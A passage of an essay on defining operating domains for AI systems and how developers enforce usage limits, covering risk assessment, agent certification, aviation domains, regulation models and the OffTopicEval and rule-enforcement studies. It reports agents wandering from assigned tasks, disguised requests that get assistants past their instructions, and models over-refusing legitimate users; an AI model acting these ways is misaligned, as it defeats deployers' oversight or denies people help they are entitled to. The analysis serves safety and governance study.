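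OpenAI's written limits and its products are harder to reconcile. In November 2025 its service terms said its services were "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The product doesn't strictly conflict with the terms, because someone can use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment without asking for a diagnosis. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists understanding lab results among the common uses, and a patient who asks what a high reading means may well treat the answer as a diagnosis.

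More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The current clause on licensed advice restricts people who build or offer tools for others, so it doesn't require patients asking for themselves to involve a professional. For most of these people, the reviewer field would read "none", and they would lack the protection that OpenAI requires from a company offering the same advice.

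## Whether a general-purpose model can have an operating domain

A clinic can write down an operating domain for a second-opinion tool built on GPT-6 Astra, even if OpenAI's published evidence supports only part of it. It is much less clear what a domain for Astra itself would cover, because people use the same model to debug code, plan holidays and interpret lab results. Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that assessors should start with each intended use and assess it separately, with its own stated domain. The paper, written for the security company Trail of Bits and reposted in June 2026, calls the risk assessment of general models "intractable" without a defined operating envelope, because they have so many applications and each brings its own risks.

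### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf compares this with aircraft certification. An aviation authority approves a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, and none has a procedure for approving vehicles in general. Asking whether a language model is safe, without saying for what, is like asking for that general approval. The comparison is imperfect, because an aircraft maker designs for a purpose from the start, while a frontier developer trains a model first and discovers many of its uses later. But it explains why a good average score on general tests wouldn't satisfy a safety engineer.

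Khlaaf also objects to calling a system safe because it does what its makers intend. An ordinary requirement might be that a car gets into the correct lane before a turn, but the car can meet it while cutting someone off. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Writing that safety requirement takes some knowledge of who else is on the road. For a language model, nobody can identify the other people it could affect until someone names the application.

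Khlaaf's domain has five categories. The table shows them with the paper's entry for a skin cancer classifier.

| Category | What the assessor states | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as finance, law or health | Human health |
| Users and agents | Who operates the system, who is subject to it, and what any human reviewer is there to do | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system where the harm or attack starts | Training data |
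| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system may treat differently | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or staff | Data |

The hazard in this entry is that the training images don't properly represent some groups of people. A clinic triggers it by using the classifier on non-white skin, which raises the risk of missed cancers. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning that its severity is "critical" (the second of four levels) and its frequency is "probable" (the second of five). The assessor then proposes a remedy, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

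The B is only an illustration, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood, the hardest part of the job, outside the paper's scope. Engineers know how often a valve or a relay fails, but they can't work out a machine-learning model's failure rate from its design, because the design determines how the model learns and not what it learns.

The category for users requires more detail than it first appears to. Khlaaf distinguishes nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and taking responsibility for the result. OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional could mean any of these three, so a domain in Khlaaf's format would need to specify the intended role.

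Assessors are supposed to go through every category and consider how they interact. Khlaaf's lists contain 16 kinds of user and human role, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, so a single application has 2,128 combinations even without the vector. An assessor can dismiss most of them at a glance, but going through them is still a lot of work for one product.

Khlaaf's domain also differs from a car's in what it lists. A driving domain lists conditions that a sensor can check, whereas protected characteristics and assets describe who or what might be harmed. A clinic can't tell from the entry "race" in the table which skin tones the classifier can handle. Somebody would have to measure the error rate for each skin tone and set a limit. Excluding darker skin would make the maker's claim accurate, but the clinic would then turn away the patients the classifier serves worst. Better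 training data would be the better remedy. Khlaaf's categories are therefore more useful for finding hazards than for telling a computer when to stop.

### The domain as one layer of a guarantee

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a domain that a computer could check more fully. The paper is about agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and then acts through tools or machinery. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed and leave people alone during rest periods. The language model turns this into a plan, which has to pass three layers of checks.

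The user layer compares the plan with the request and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that omits the water or sends the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under current conditions. It blocks the visit to room 15 because staff are carrying out a clinical procedure there, and it caps the robot's speed in the corridor to room 12 because the light is dim. The functional layer controls the robot's movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force when the robot hands over a glass.

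The operating domain belongs to the middle layer. If W is the set of all states of the world that the robot might meet, the domain is a certified subset of it:

W_ODD ⊆ W

Bensalem and colleagues describe this subset along five dimensions. Three come from existing work on domains: physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. They add governance (who has authorised what) and social norms such as privacy. For example, a hospital may forbid a robot to cross a crowded corridor at certain hours, even if the robot is able to do so.

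Even inside the domain, the layer limits the agent to an autonomy envelope, written (L, Π, H), where L is the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and H how long the agent may work before the next checkpoint. As conditions get worse, the layer can shrink the envelope before it stops the agent altogether.

The chance that the whole system behaves safely is then a product of three probabilities:

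P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_U is the chance that the user layer does its job, p_O|U is the chance that the operational layer does its job given that the user layer has, and p_F|OU is the chance that the functional layer does its job given that the other two have. With made-up values of 99%, 98% and 99%, the result is 96.0%. If p_O|U is really 94%, the result is 92.1%, so an error in one layer's estimate causes an error almost as large in the result.

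Nobody can yet estimate these numbers well for a language model. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so statistics that assume independent samples don't apply. If the same model runs in several layers, one failure may defeat them all. Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates", and they admit a system could meet the target by blocking every action.

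Their stronger claim, that any adequate design needs these three layers, rests on the order in which information arrives: first the request, then the sensor readings, then the movement. This argument is persuasive for a robot but less so for an agent that edits spreadsheets, which has no arm force to limit and whose environment is mostly more text. Even for the robot, the design confines the problem of interpreting language to the user layer without solving it. A sensor can detect that a corridor is dim, but whether a plan matches what the caregiver meant can still only be judged as a probability.

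### Two domains for one aircraft system

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for those of the AI component inside it, which is confusing for anyone who knows the second term from automated driving. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines both domains for a research system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. The system has one neural network for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones.

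| Condition | Whole system | Vertical network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Up to 10,000 feet above or below one's own aircraft |
| Climb or descent | Up to 5,000 feet a minute | Up to 5,000 feet a minute |
| Horizontal airspeed | Up to 600 knots | Not listed |
| Bad weather | Excluded | Not listed |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |

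The network's job determines its domain. The relevant input is the difference in height between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitude. Its time horizon is up to 60 seconds, and two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet a minute each would close 10,000 feet in that time, so the limit in the table is 10,000 feet.

Precise entries can still be unrealistic. The vertical network's domain assumes that pilots react in zero seconds, so on a strict reading it excludes every real flight. Werner and colleagues took the figure from earlier research and openly use it as a simplification, but a regulator would have to reject it. How complete a domain is also depends on who writes it. Another team had already specified a domain for collision avoidance with six attributes. Werner and colleagues' equivalent has 16 by their count, including how quickly the aircraft can turn, which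 can change the best advice.

The component's domain must also describe how the data are distributed, since a network's test results hold only for data from the same distribution. The component's domain may be wider than the system's, because training on a broader range of data can make a network more stable. This is a good precedent for language models, since a clinic's tool could have a narrow domain even though the model inside it was trained on text on many subjects.

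But EASA wants both descriptions. A company that builds on a frontier model can say where its product will operate, but it can't describe the distribution of the training data because developers don't disclose enough about that data.

EASA hasn't decided how to treat language models. It proposed detailed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance covering more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and operations with no human present. In a paper for a regional conference in September, EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for experts to discuss. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA considers "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can follow, unsuitable for such uses.

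The conference paper suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody verifies its output fully and independently. A language model that drafts a summary of maintenance records could therefore be used without it if an engineer checks every line against the originals. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough on its own, and it tells authorities to ask what a system should not be used for.

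### Language, and skills nobody listed

The best reply to several objections to an AI operating domain is that the domain should belong to the product somebody builds with the model. Those objections assume it would belong to the model itself. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, lists what the builder of such a product has to settle: the data and tools open to the model, the evidence and checks it needs before it acts, and how the system halts a dangerous or doubtful step. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes specifying an agent similarly, by the knowledge it draws on, the tools it can use and the approvals it needs. A deployer can settle these details for its own product, which a developer can't do for every product built with the model.

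This reply helps with the most obvious difference from driving: language has no equivalent of a speedometer or a rain gauge. A question about the right dose of a painkiller for a 30-kilogram child differs by one word from the same question about a 30-kilogram dog, but the first is medical and the second veterinary. Two versions of the child's question may mean the same thing and share hardly any words. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a suitable way to measure the distance between such meanings, so there is no agreed way to say how far a request is from the edge of a domain.

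A product can put its boundary around actions instead. *Mozi* (2026), a system of agents for drug discovery, defines which of the actions an agent might attempt are valid. The agent that searches the literature, for example, may not start expensive simulations or overwrite experimental data. A computer can check this rule exactly, however the request is worded, but it can't check what an agent does within a permitted action. An agent with permission to send email can send a polite reminder or a libel.

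The limits of a car's operating domain aren't perfectly precise either. Light drizzle, for example, is a borderline case for DRIVE PILOT. But a car maker can choose a threshold for rain and measure it, while a chatbot's maker has no comparable threshold for many subjects.

A model's skills also carry over to uses that nobody listed. A model that a law firm has tested on English contracts may be excellent at Portuguese ones, but a strict domain would forbid that use. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends language-model agents especially for open-ended work whose conditions nobody can list before deployment. If these models are best at such work, requiring a list of conditions would remove much of their value.

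The reply is that even when the model's skill carries over to a new use, the evidence of its reliability doesn't. The firm knows how often the model misses a clause in English contracts but not in Portuguese ones. The same mistake can also have different consequences, since a wrong dose loses a pharmacology student a mark but may seriously harm a patient. A domain can mark the uses for which somebody has evidence without implying that the model fails everywhere else, and the firm can widen it after testing the model on some Portuguese contracts. Still, useful work has to wait for the tests, and a small firm may never run them.

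### Adversaries and agents that wander

Some users disguise their requests to avoid detection, a problem that automated driving systems don't face when detecting rain. Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard and includes it in the same assessment. This works for identifying attacks but less well for rating their frequency, because an attack rated "remote" can become "frequent" within a day if somebody publishes the method.

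A boundary around tools is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. If an appointment-booking assistant has no access to patients' records, no clever message will make it reveal them. But restricting the product's domain doesn't remove knowledge from the underlying model. That model also learned a great deal of chemistry, and a user who gets past the assistant's instructions can ask about it.

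Agents create a further difficulty because they can leave their assigned task unprompted, as developers' own tests have found. A car leaves its domain when conditions change or the driver takes it outside, whereas an agent can leave by following a plan it made itself. Because the same instruction may produce different plans on different occasions, as Bensalem and colleagues note, testing one plan gives only limited evidence about the next.

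The autonomy envelope is the best available reply. A deployer can restrict the agent's tools and make it stop for approval after a set time, which limits how much of a bad plan it can carry out. But the check on its plans has to be independent of the agent. If one language model writes the plan and another copy judges it, both may make the same mistake, and even models from different developers share much of their training data. For the robot's movements, Bensalem and colleagues suggest a separate physics model that has nothing in common with the language model. An agent that negotiates contracts can't be checked against physics in this way. Their framework also covers only single agents, so it doesn't certify the messages agents send one another, through which an agent can also pick up a task nobody gave it.

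### Thousands of products and frequent updates

One frontier model may serve thousands of products, so assessing each use would take a lot of work. If 5,000 companies build on a model and each assessment takes 200 hours, the total is a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. Each company, though, would need only five weeks of one person's time. That is reasonable for a diagnostic tool but far too much for an app that suggests pet names, so the depth of the assessment would have to vary with the stakes.

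Aviation also shows how to divide such work. An engine has its own type certificate, with operating limits, and several kinds of aircraft can use it. The aircraft maker doesn't have to prove again that the engine works, but it must respect the limits and show that the combination is safe. Similarly, an AI developer could publish test results and known failures for each broad type of task, and a deployer could then add evidence about its own users and setting. At present developers publish too little for this, and most deployers lack the expertise to supply what is missing.

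Models also change within months. If a clinic needs four months to assess a model that the developer replaces after six, its evidence is current for only two months. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins* advises engineers to treat the model as an interchangeable module, so they can replace it without rebuilding the rest. That is good software design, but evidence about the old model doesn't carry over to the new one. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the structure of their guarantee still applies when the model changes, but all its probabilities have to be measured again.

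A deployer's written domain can stay the same after a model update, as a car's does in California, because "adult patients, in English, typed notes only" doesn't depend on the model's version. It can also stay the same under a new usage policy that still allows the use. But after an update, the deployer needs new evidence that the product works in that domain. A deployer who keeps its test cases and runs them on every new version can renew some of that evidence in days, but not the evidence about how clinicians respond to the answers.

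### Regulating the use, the model or the company

These replies concern a model that makes mistakes in ordinary work. But for the most severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, the intended use hardly matters. A model that could guide a novice through making one is as dangerous in a homework helper as in a laboratory tool, at least if users can get past the product's safeguards.

The earlier formula shows why. Suppose ordinary use causes 1 harm per million uses, and one use in a billion causes a harm 10,000 times as bad. The rare use then adds the equivalent of 10 ordinary harms per million uses, ten times the harm from all other uses. A statement of intended use doesn't reduce that harm unless it prevents the rare use.

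*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for rules based on what a model might be able to do. The paper, whose 24 authors include some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gives three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and models spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might include licences. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether and how to release them.

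This approach requires deciding which models to cover. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the computing threshold but beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because it used more computing power to reason before answering. A law could instead define covered models by their dangerous properties, but a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them.

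Both criticisms come from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposes regulating the company. (Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper.) Its illustrative rules would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The paper compares this with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Some dangers, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages the safety systems, don't come from any one model. Others come from combining models. A capable agent without knowledge of dangerous biology may become dangerous when paired with a weaker model that has it, even if neither is dangerous alone.

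Ball and Ramakrishnan start from nearly the same premise as Khlaaf. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se" and that safety usually belongs to the systems and processes around the model. Khlaaf concludes that assessors should evaluate each use separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that this would be hopeless for frontier risks, because lawmakers can't foresee the uses and a user can't detect deceptive behaviour that arose during training.

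They also think that use-based rules are too burdensome. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, insurance, health care and other services. They argue that it might have covered an employer who just advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Their hypothetical employer is a small business, although by their own account the bill covered only larger users. Their broader complaint is fair, since the bill counted almost any contributing choice as a decision. But it is an argument against vague definitions of use, and Khlaaf would presumably agree with it, because a good operating domain specifies exactly which task the system performs.

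Regulating the company also has gaps. A firm that spends $900 million would fall below the illustrative threshold, even if it had cheaply copied a leading model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies would have to do, and they don't claim that their scheme would replace every other rule. A hospital couldn't tell whether a model reads discharge letters correctly from knowing that the model's developer is supervised.

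For severe harm, then, there is a much stronger case for examining a model's capabilities and the company developing it than for relying on intended use, and a narrow statement of purpose shouldn't excuse a developer from scrutiny of either. For ordinary errors, the product's domain is more useful, because how often they occur and how much damage they do depend on the setting.

### Uses that can have a domain

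A domain is easiest to state when the users and inputs are known in advance, when separate software limits the model's actions, and when a person or program can check the result. The table applies these tests to some of the uses above and a few others.

| Use | Can someone state a domain? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that advises pilots on collisions | Yes | Its main inputs are numbers with known ranges |
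| Extracting dates and amounts from one company's invoices | Yes | The documents are familiar, and anyone can check the output against them |
| Care robot that follows spoken requests | For places, times, speed and force | Whether a plan matches the request remains uncertain |
| Drug-discovery agents with separate roles | For their actions | Permissions limit the tools, not the quality of a hypothesis |
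| Second opinion for a clinician | Mostly | "Common complaint" needs a list, and somebody must measure how well clinicians catch errors |
| Agent with a web browser and a payment card | Only with fewer sites and a spending limit | Anyone can write a page that the agent will read |
| General chatbot | No | The user chooses the task after release |
| Model that anyone can download | Not by the developer | The developer doesn't know the product, though a deployer may |

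A general-purpose model also has the least advantage over ordinary software in the uses near the top. A company could read its invoices with a much simpler program. The chatbot near the bottom attracts hundreds of millions of people because they can ask it anything. Its developer can publish the tests it has run and the failures it found, and can block some subjects, but the chatbot will still answer many questions of kinds that nobody has tested.

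## How AI developers hold users to their stated limits

When a model runs on its developer's own computers, several controls apply to its use. The developer may have approved the customer beforehand. The deployer's instructions limit the model to a task, the model may decline a request, and a classifier (a separate program trained to recognise forbidden content) may block the request or the answer. The developer can later check an account for patterns of misuse and suspend it, and the customer can appeal. Instructions, refusals and classifiers are run-time safeguards, like the geofence in a car, but they act on language rather than location.

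### The review that OpenAI dropped

In 2021 and most of 2022, OpenAI approved each application individually. A company needed approval before it could serve a model's output to more than five people, including its own staff. If a company launched without approval, OpenAI could revoke its access key immediately and close its account permanently, according to Packt's *Going live*, a guide for programmers from that period. Applicants used OpenAI's review form to confirm that they had read its guidelines, to name the application's main use and to list the model features it relied on.

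OpenAI's rules were specific. Its changelog shows that in February 2021 it clarified a ban on generators of tweets and Instagram posts, and two weeks later it added detailed case-by-case requirements. By November the guidelines listed uses that it would almost always approve. The process resembled California's permits for automated cars, because a reviewer considered one product and its use before its public release. But OpenAI's reviewers had much less evidence. On the form OpenAI used in late 2022, applicants supplied a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes, which can show what an application is for but hardly how often it fails.

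On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting companies launch applications as soon as they had submitted the form, provided they followed its policies. A member of OpenAI's forum called this "a sort of self-assessment" in the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*. Two weeks later, and three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring the form and turned to monitoring, partly automated and partly manual. According to its announcement, which a customer quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company expected this to prevent misuse better and cause developers less friction.

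OpenAI later said it had approved the overwhelming majority of the apps it vetted. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the review achieved little or whether it deterred people with bad ideas from applying and led others to fix their products first.

Approval covers only what a customer plans at the time of review, and more careful reviewers wouldn't fix that. A recipe app approved in March can start advising diabetics on their diet in June. Monitoring can in principle detect the change. But once OpenAI stopped asking customers what they had built, it had to infer each product's purpose from the requests it received, and a request for a low-sugar menu looks much the same whether it comes from a recipe app or a diabetes clinic.

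### Where approval has come back

OpenAI now requires prior approval again for a few kinds of customer. According to its *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026), a summary of the changes that took effect on 20 November, these include anyone who wants to use its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and any "model-access intermediary", a service through which third parties reach the models directly. A company that only builds a model into its own product is not an intermediary. A company therefore needs approval to resell access to a model but not to launch a symptom checker built on one, although the symptom checker must still follow the rules on professional involvement.

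In cybersecurity and biology, approval works in the opposite direction from the 2021 review. Everyone gets the model with strict safeguards, and customers who pass a check get looser ones. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program both work this way, each with its own eligibility criteria. OpenAI has widened access to a model called GPT-Rosalind for selected American and allied government partners in public health and biodefence, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes national security partnership principles for government AI use*.

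Such programmes make sense where defenders and attackers may ask the same question. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask about the same software flaw, and a classifier given only the question can't tell them apart. Checking the customer adds information that the text doesn't contain. The check can still fail if someone steals a verified customer's login or an employee abuses it, and it may exclude a capable researcher without an institution. Like the safeguards it loosens, the check concerns deliberate harm, not the model's accuracy.

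### Narrow instructions for a broad model

Most deployers use a system prompt to limit what a model will do. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. A bank might tell its assistant to answer questions about accounts and decline everything else. These instructions are easy to write, but the model may not always follow them, because it receives both the bank's instructions and the customer's message as text, and only its training makes it prioritize the bank's instructions.

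Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to an assigned task in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a human resources helper. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, a stock reply for anything else, and rules for resisting manipulation. Each assistant got 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They also had another model reword the off-topic questions to seem part of the assistant's job while still asking for the same thing. They tested 20 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English.

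Their score combines two rates. If A is the share of suitable questions that the model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions, then

score = 2AR / (A + R)

This is a harmonic mean, so a model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. The table gives the English results for eight of the models.

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions declined | Disguised ones declined | Score |
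|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |

Mistral had the best score of the open models in the main comparison, but it refused more than a quarter of the users it was supposed to help. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every plain off-topic question but declined most of the disguised ones, which is hard to explain if refusals depend on a stable idea of the task. Qwen-3 (235B) declined 28.7% of disguised questions in English and 61.6% in Hindi, so a deployer can't assume that a limit tested in one language works equally well in another.

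One lapse could also lead to more. As a human resources helper, Llama-3.3 normally declined 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but after answering a disguised one in the same conversation, it declined only 53.0% of plain ones. Mistral still declined more than 99% of plain ones after a lapse but became much worse at declining disguised ones. Letting the model reason first lowered the scores of five of the seven Qwen models tested both ways and raised those of the other two.

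Adding a line of text after each user message helped some models a great deal. When Lei and colleagues used such a line to tell Llama-3.3 to return to its system prompt before answering, the model declined 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of suitable ones. Its score rose from 54 to 95. But with the same line, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 56.6% of suitable questions, down from 96.7%. Another line, which asked the model to first restate the question in its simplest form, raised GPT-5's score by three points. A deployer would have to test such a line on its own model and tasks before relying on it.

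These refusal rates estimate d in the earlier formula, the share of outside uses that a monitor catches. Even a high rate allows errors in both directions. Suppose an assistant built on GPT-5 gets a million requests a month, and 10% are plainly off-topic. At the rates in the table, it would answer about 1,600 requests it should decline and decline about 8,600 it should answer. The deployer would probably hear about the wrongly declined requests first, and might loosen the instructions.

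All of these models are now old, and the leading closed models were already good at this in 2025. The study's design is a bigger concern than the models' age. Its off-topic questions were harmless exam questions, and Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers them has lost control in a way that could extend to serious limits. They may be right, but a model could chat about geology and still refuse to reveal someone's bank balance. Exam questions are also far from most assistants' jobs. A deployer is more likely to have to decide whether a bank's assistant should explain the tax on savings interest, which is harder than deciding whether it should answer a question about geology.

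### Rules in ordinary code

A deployer can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking the agent's actions with ordinary software. Suppose an airline lets passengers cancel only their own tickets. The airline can put that rule in the system prompt, or it can have the cancellation program compare the passenger's identity with the name on the ticket. The program would reject the request if they differ, even if the model wrongly approved it.

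In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) investigated how many rules such checks can enforce. They started with 80 sets of safety and security tests for AI agents and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven sets contained verifiable rules. The researchers chose an airline agent and an in-car voice assistant from these seven. They also added a medical records assistant and had language models write its rules.

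After the researchers set aside sentences that weren't really requirements, 126 rules remained. Simple or moderately complex code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and nearly all of those 93 needed only basic checks, such as comparing two fields or making the user press a button to confirm. The researchers then ran each agent with and without the checks, keeping the full rules in the system prompt in both conditions.

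| Agent | Model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The violation rate rose to 62% for the medical agent when simulated users tried to make it break a rule, and to 78% when it also had general web tools instead of eight specific ones. With the checks on, no run broke a rule. This was expected because Hong and colleagues counted only violations that their code could detect, and the same code blocked them.

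The results for completed tasks are more informative, since checks might be expected to get in the way. The gains for the in-car and medical agents were large enough to rule out chance, but those for the airline agent were not. Hong and colleagues suggest that checks help because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining what went wrong and can try something else, whereas an unchecked agent finishes the task wrongly.

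Code couldn't enforce the remaining quarter of the rules, which concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and matters of common sense. For example, "Do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks" requires common sense because somebody has to decide what counts as asking. The airline could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". A computer can check that rule perfectly, but the rule would frustrate any customer who writes "refund for my trouble". Ten medical rules were beyond the researchers because they required expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital has people with this knowledge, but it would have to pay for their time.

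### What classifiers can see

Developers also run classifiers that the deployer doesn't write and usually can't change. A classifier can stop a request that the model would have answered, and the developer can update the classifier without retraining the model. Classifiers still produce misses and false alarms, and when violations are rare, the false alarms outnumber the misses.

Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 break the rules and the classifier catches 95. It also flags about 5,000 requests that follow the rules, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. These figures are invented, but any developer with hundreds of millions of users has some version of this problem. This supports Anthropic's statement that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation of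 its policy.

A classifier also can't check conditions that depend on what happens after the answer leaves the developer's computers, such as the human review that Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rely on in high-stakes uses. It can identify an answer as medical advice, but it can't detect whether a doctor read it carefully, glanced at it or never saw it. For those uses, this is a much larger gap than the cases the classifier misses.

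### Monitoring, suspension and appeal

Some misuse is visible only over time. A single message to a stranger is normal, but ten thousand similar ones from linked accounts look like fraud. Anthropic has a team that monitors for breaches and may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or terminate its access. OpenAI can also withdraw access and lets customers appeal, but its policy does not specify which breach leads to which penalty.

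Monitoring comes too late to protect the first victims of misuse, and it works less well when a deployer sits between the developer and the users. The developer may see only one business account for 50,000 people, one of whom is misusing the product. Suspending the account would cut off everyone else, and a clinic could lose its software in the middle of a working day. A developer may reasonably hesitate to do that, especially when the customer pays well. An individual whose account is suspended may open a new one. Anthropic prohibits this but can enforce the rule only if it recognises the person.

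Published counts of banned accounts would therefore be hard to interpret without a good deal of other information. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 20,000 of them are used in ways it prohibits. The developer bans half of those and wrongly bans one in every thousand of the rest. It would report 19,980 bans, close to the true number of offending accounts, but about half of the bans would be mistakes and 10,000 offending accounts would still be active. If reported bans doubled the next year, misuse might have doubled, detection might have improved, or a few people might have opened thousands of accounts.

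An outsider could learn more from the share of appeals that succeed and from an independent check of a random sample of unflagged accounts. Case studies of misuse are useful for describing methods, but they include only the cases that a developer found and are likely to concentrate on fraud, hacking and propaganda. A monitoring team would see little sign of a company letting an AI rank its job applicants without human review.

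### After the download

Nearly all of this depends on the developer running the model. Once people can download the weights, control passes to whoever has them.

| Control | Developer hosts the model | Anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the customer | Possible | None after the download |
| System prompt | The deployer writes it | Whoever runs the model writes it |
| The model's refusals | The developer trains and updates them | They remain until somebody retrains the model |
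| Checks in ordinary code | The deployer may add them | Whoever runs the model may add them |
| Classifiers | The developer runs them | They work only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Monitoring and suspension | Possible | Impossible for the developer |

A careful hospital loses little when it runs a model without the developer's oversight. It can write its own instructions, add its own checks and keep patient data on site, and it may well monitor its staff more closely than the developer would. The lack of oversight matters for users who don't want to follow the limits. A licence may be the only thing still restricting them, and the developer might never learn that they broke it.

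### A clause that changed while the model did not

Even when developers control the model, what their products do can differ from what their policies say. Before 29 October 2025, OpenAI's policy required review by a qualified professional, and disclosure of the AI's role, for tailored legal, medical or financial advice. The version issued that day instead required the "appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional. OpenAI described the revision as a single set of policies for all its products. Some people concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering questions about health and law, but OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

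The policy and the model's behavior did not contradict each other, because the policy governed what people were allowed to do with the answers, while training governed which answers they got. Someone who compared only the old and new policy texts could have reported either a stricter rule, because it now covered every product, or a looser one, because it required "involvement" instead of "review" and had dropped the duty to disclose. A patient using ChatGPT could not have noticed either change. Tesla's manual and its speed software differed in a similar way.

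The current wording fits the product better because it no longer appears to restrict what ChatGPT's own users do. A regulator would still have to test the model to find out what answers those users get.

### A customer that refused the limits

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US Defense Department to two limits on its use of Claude. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

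The government did far more than end a contract. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. As of September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

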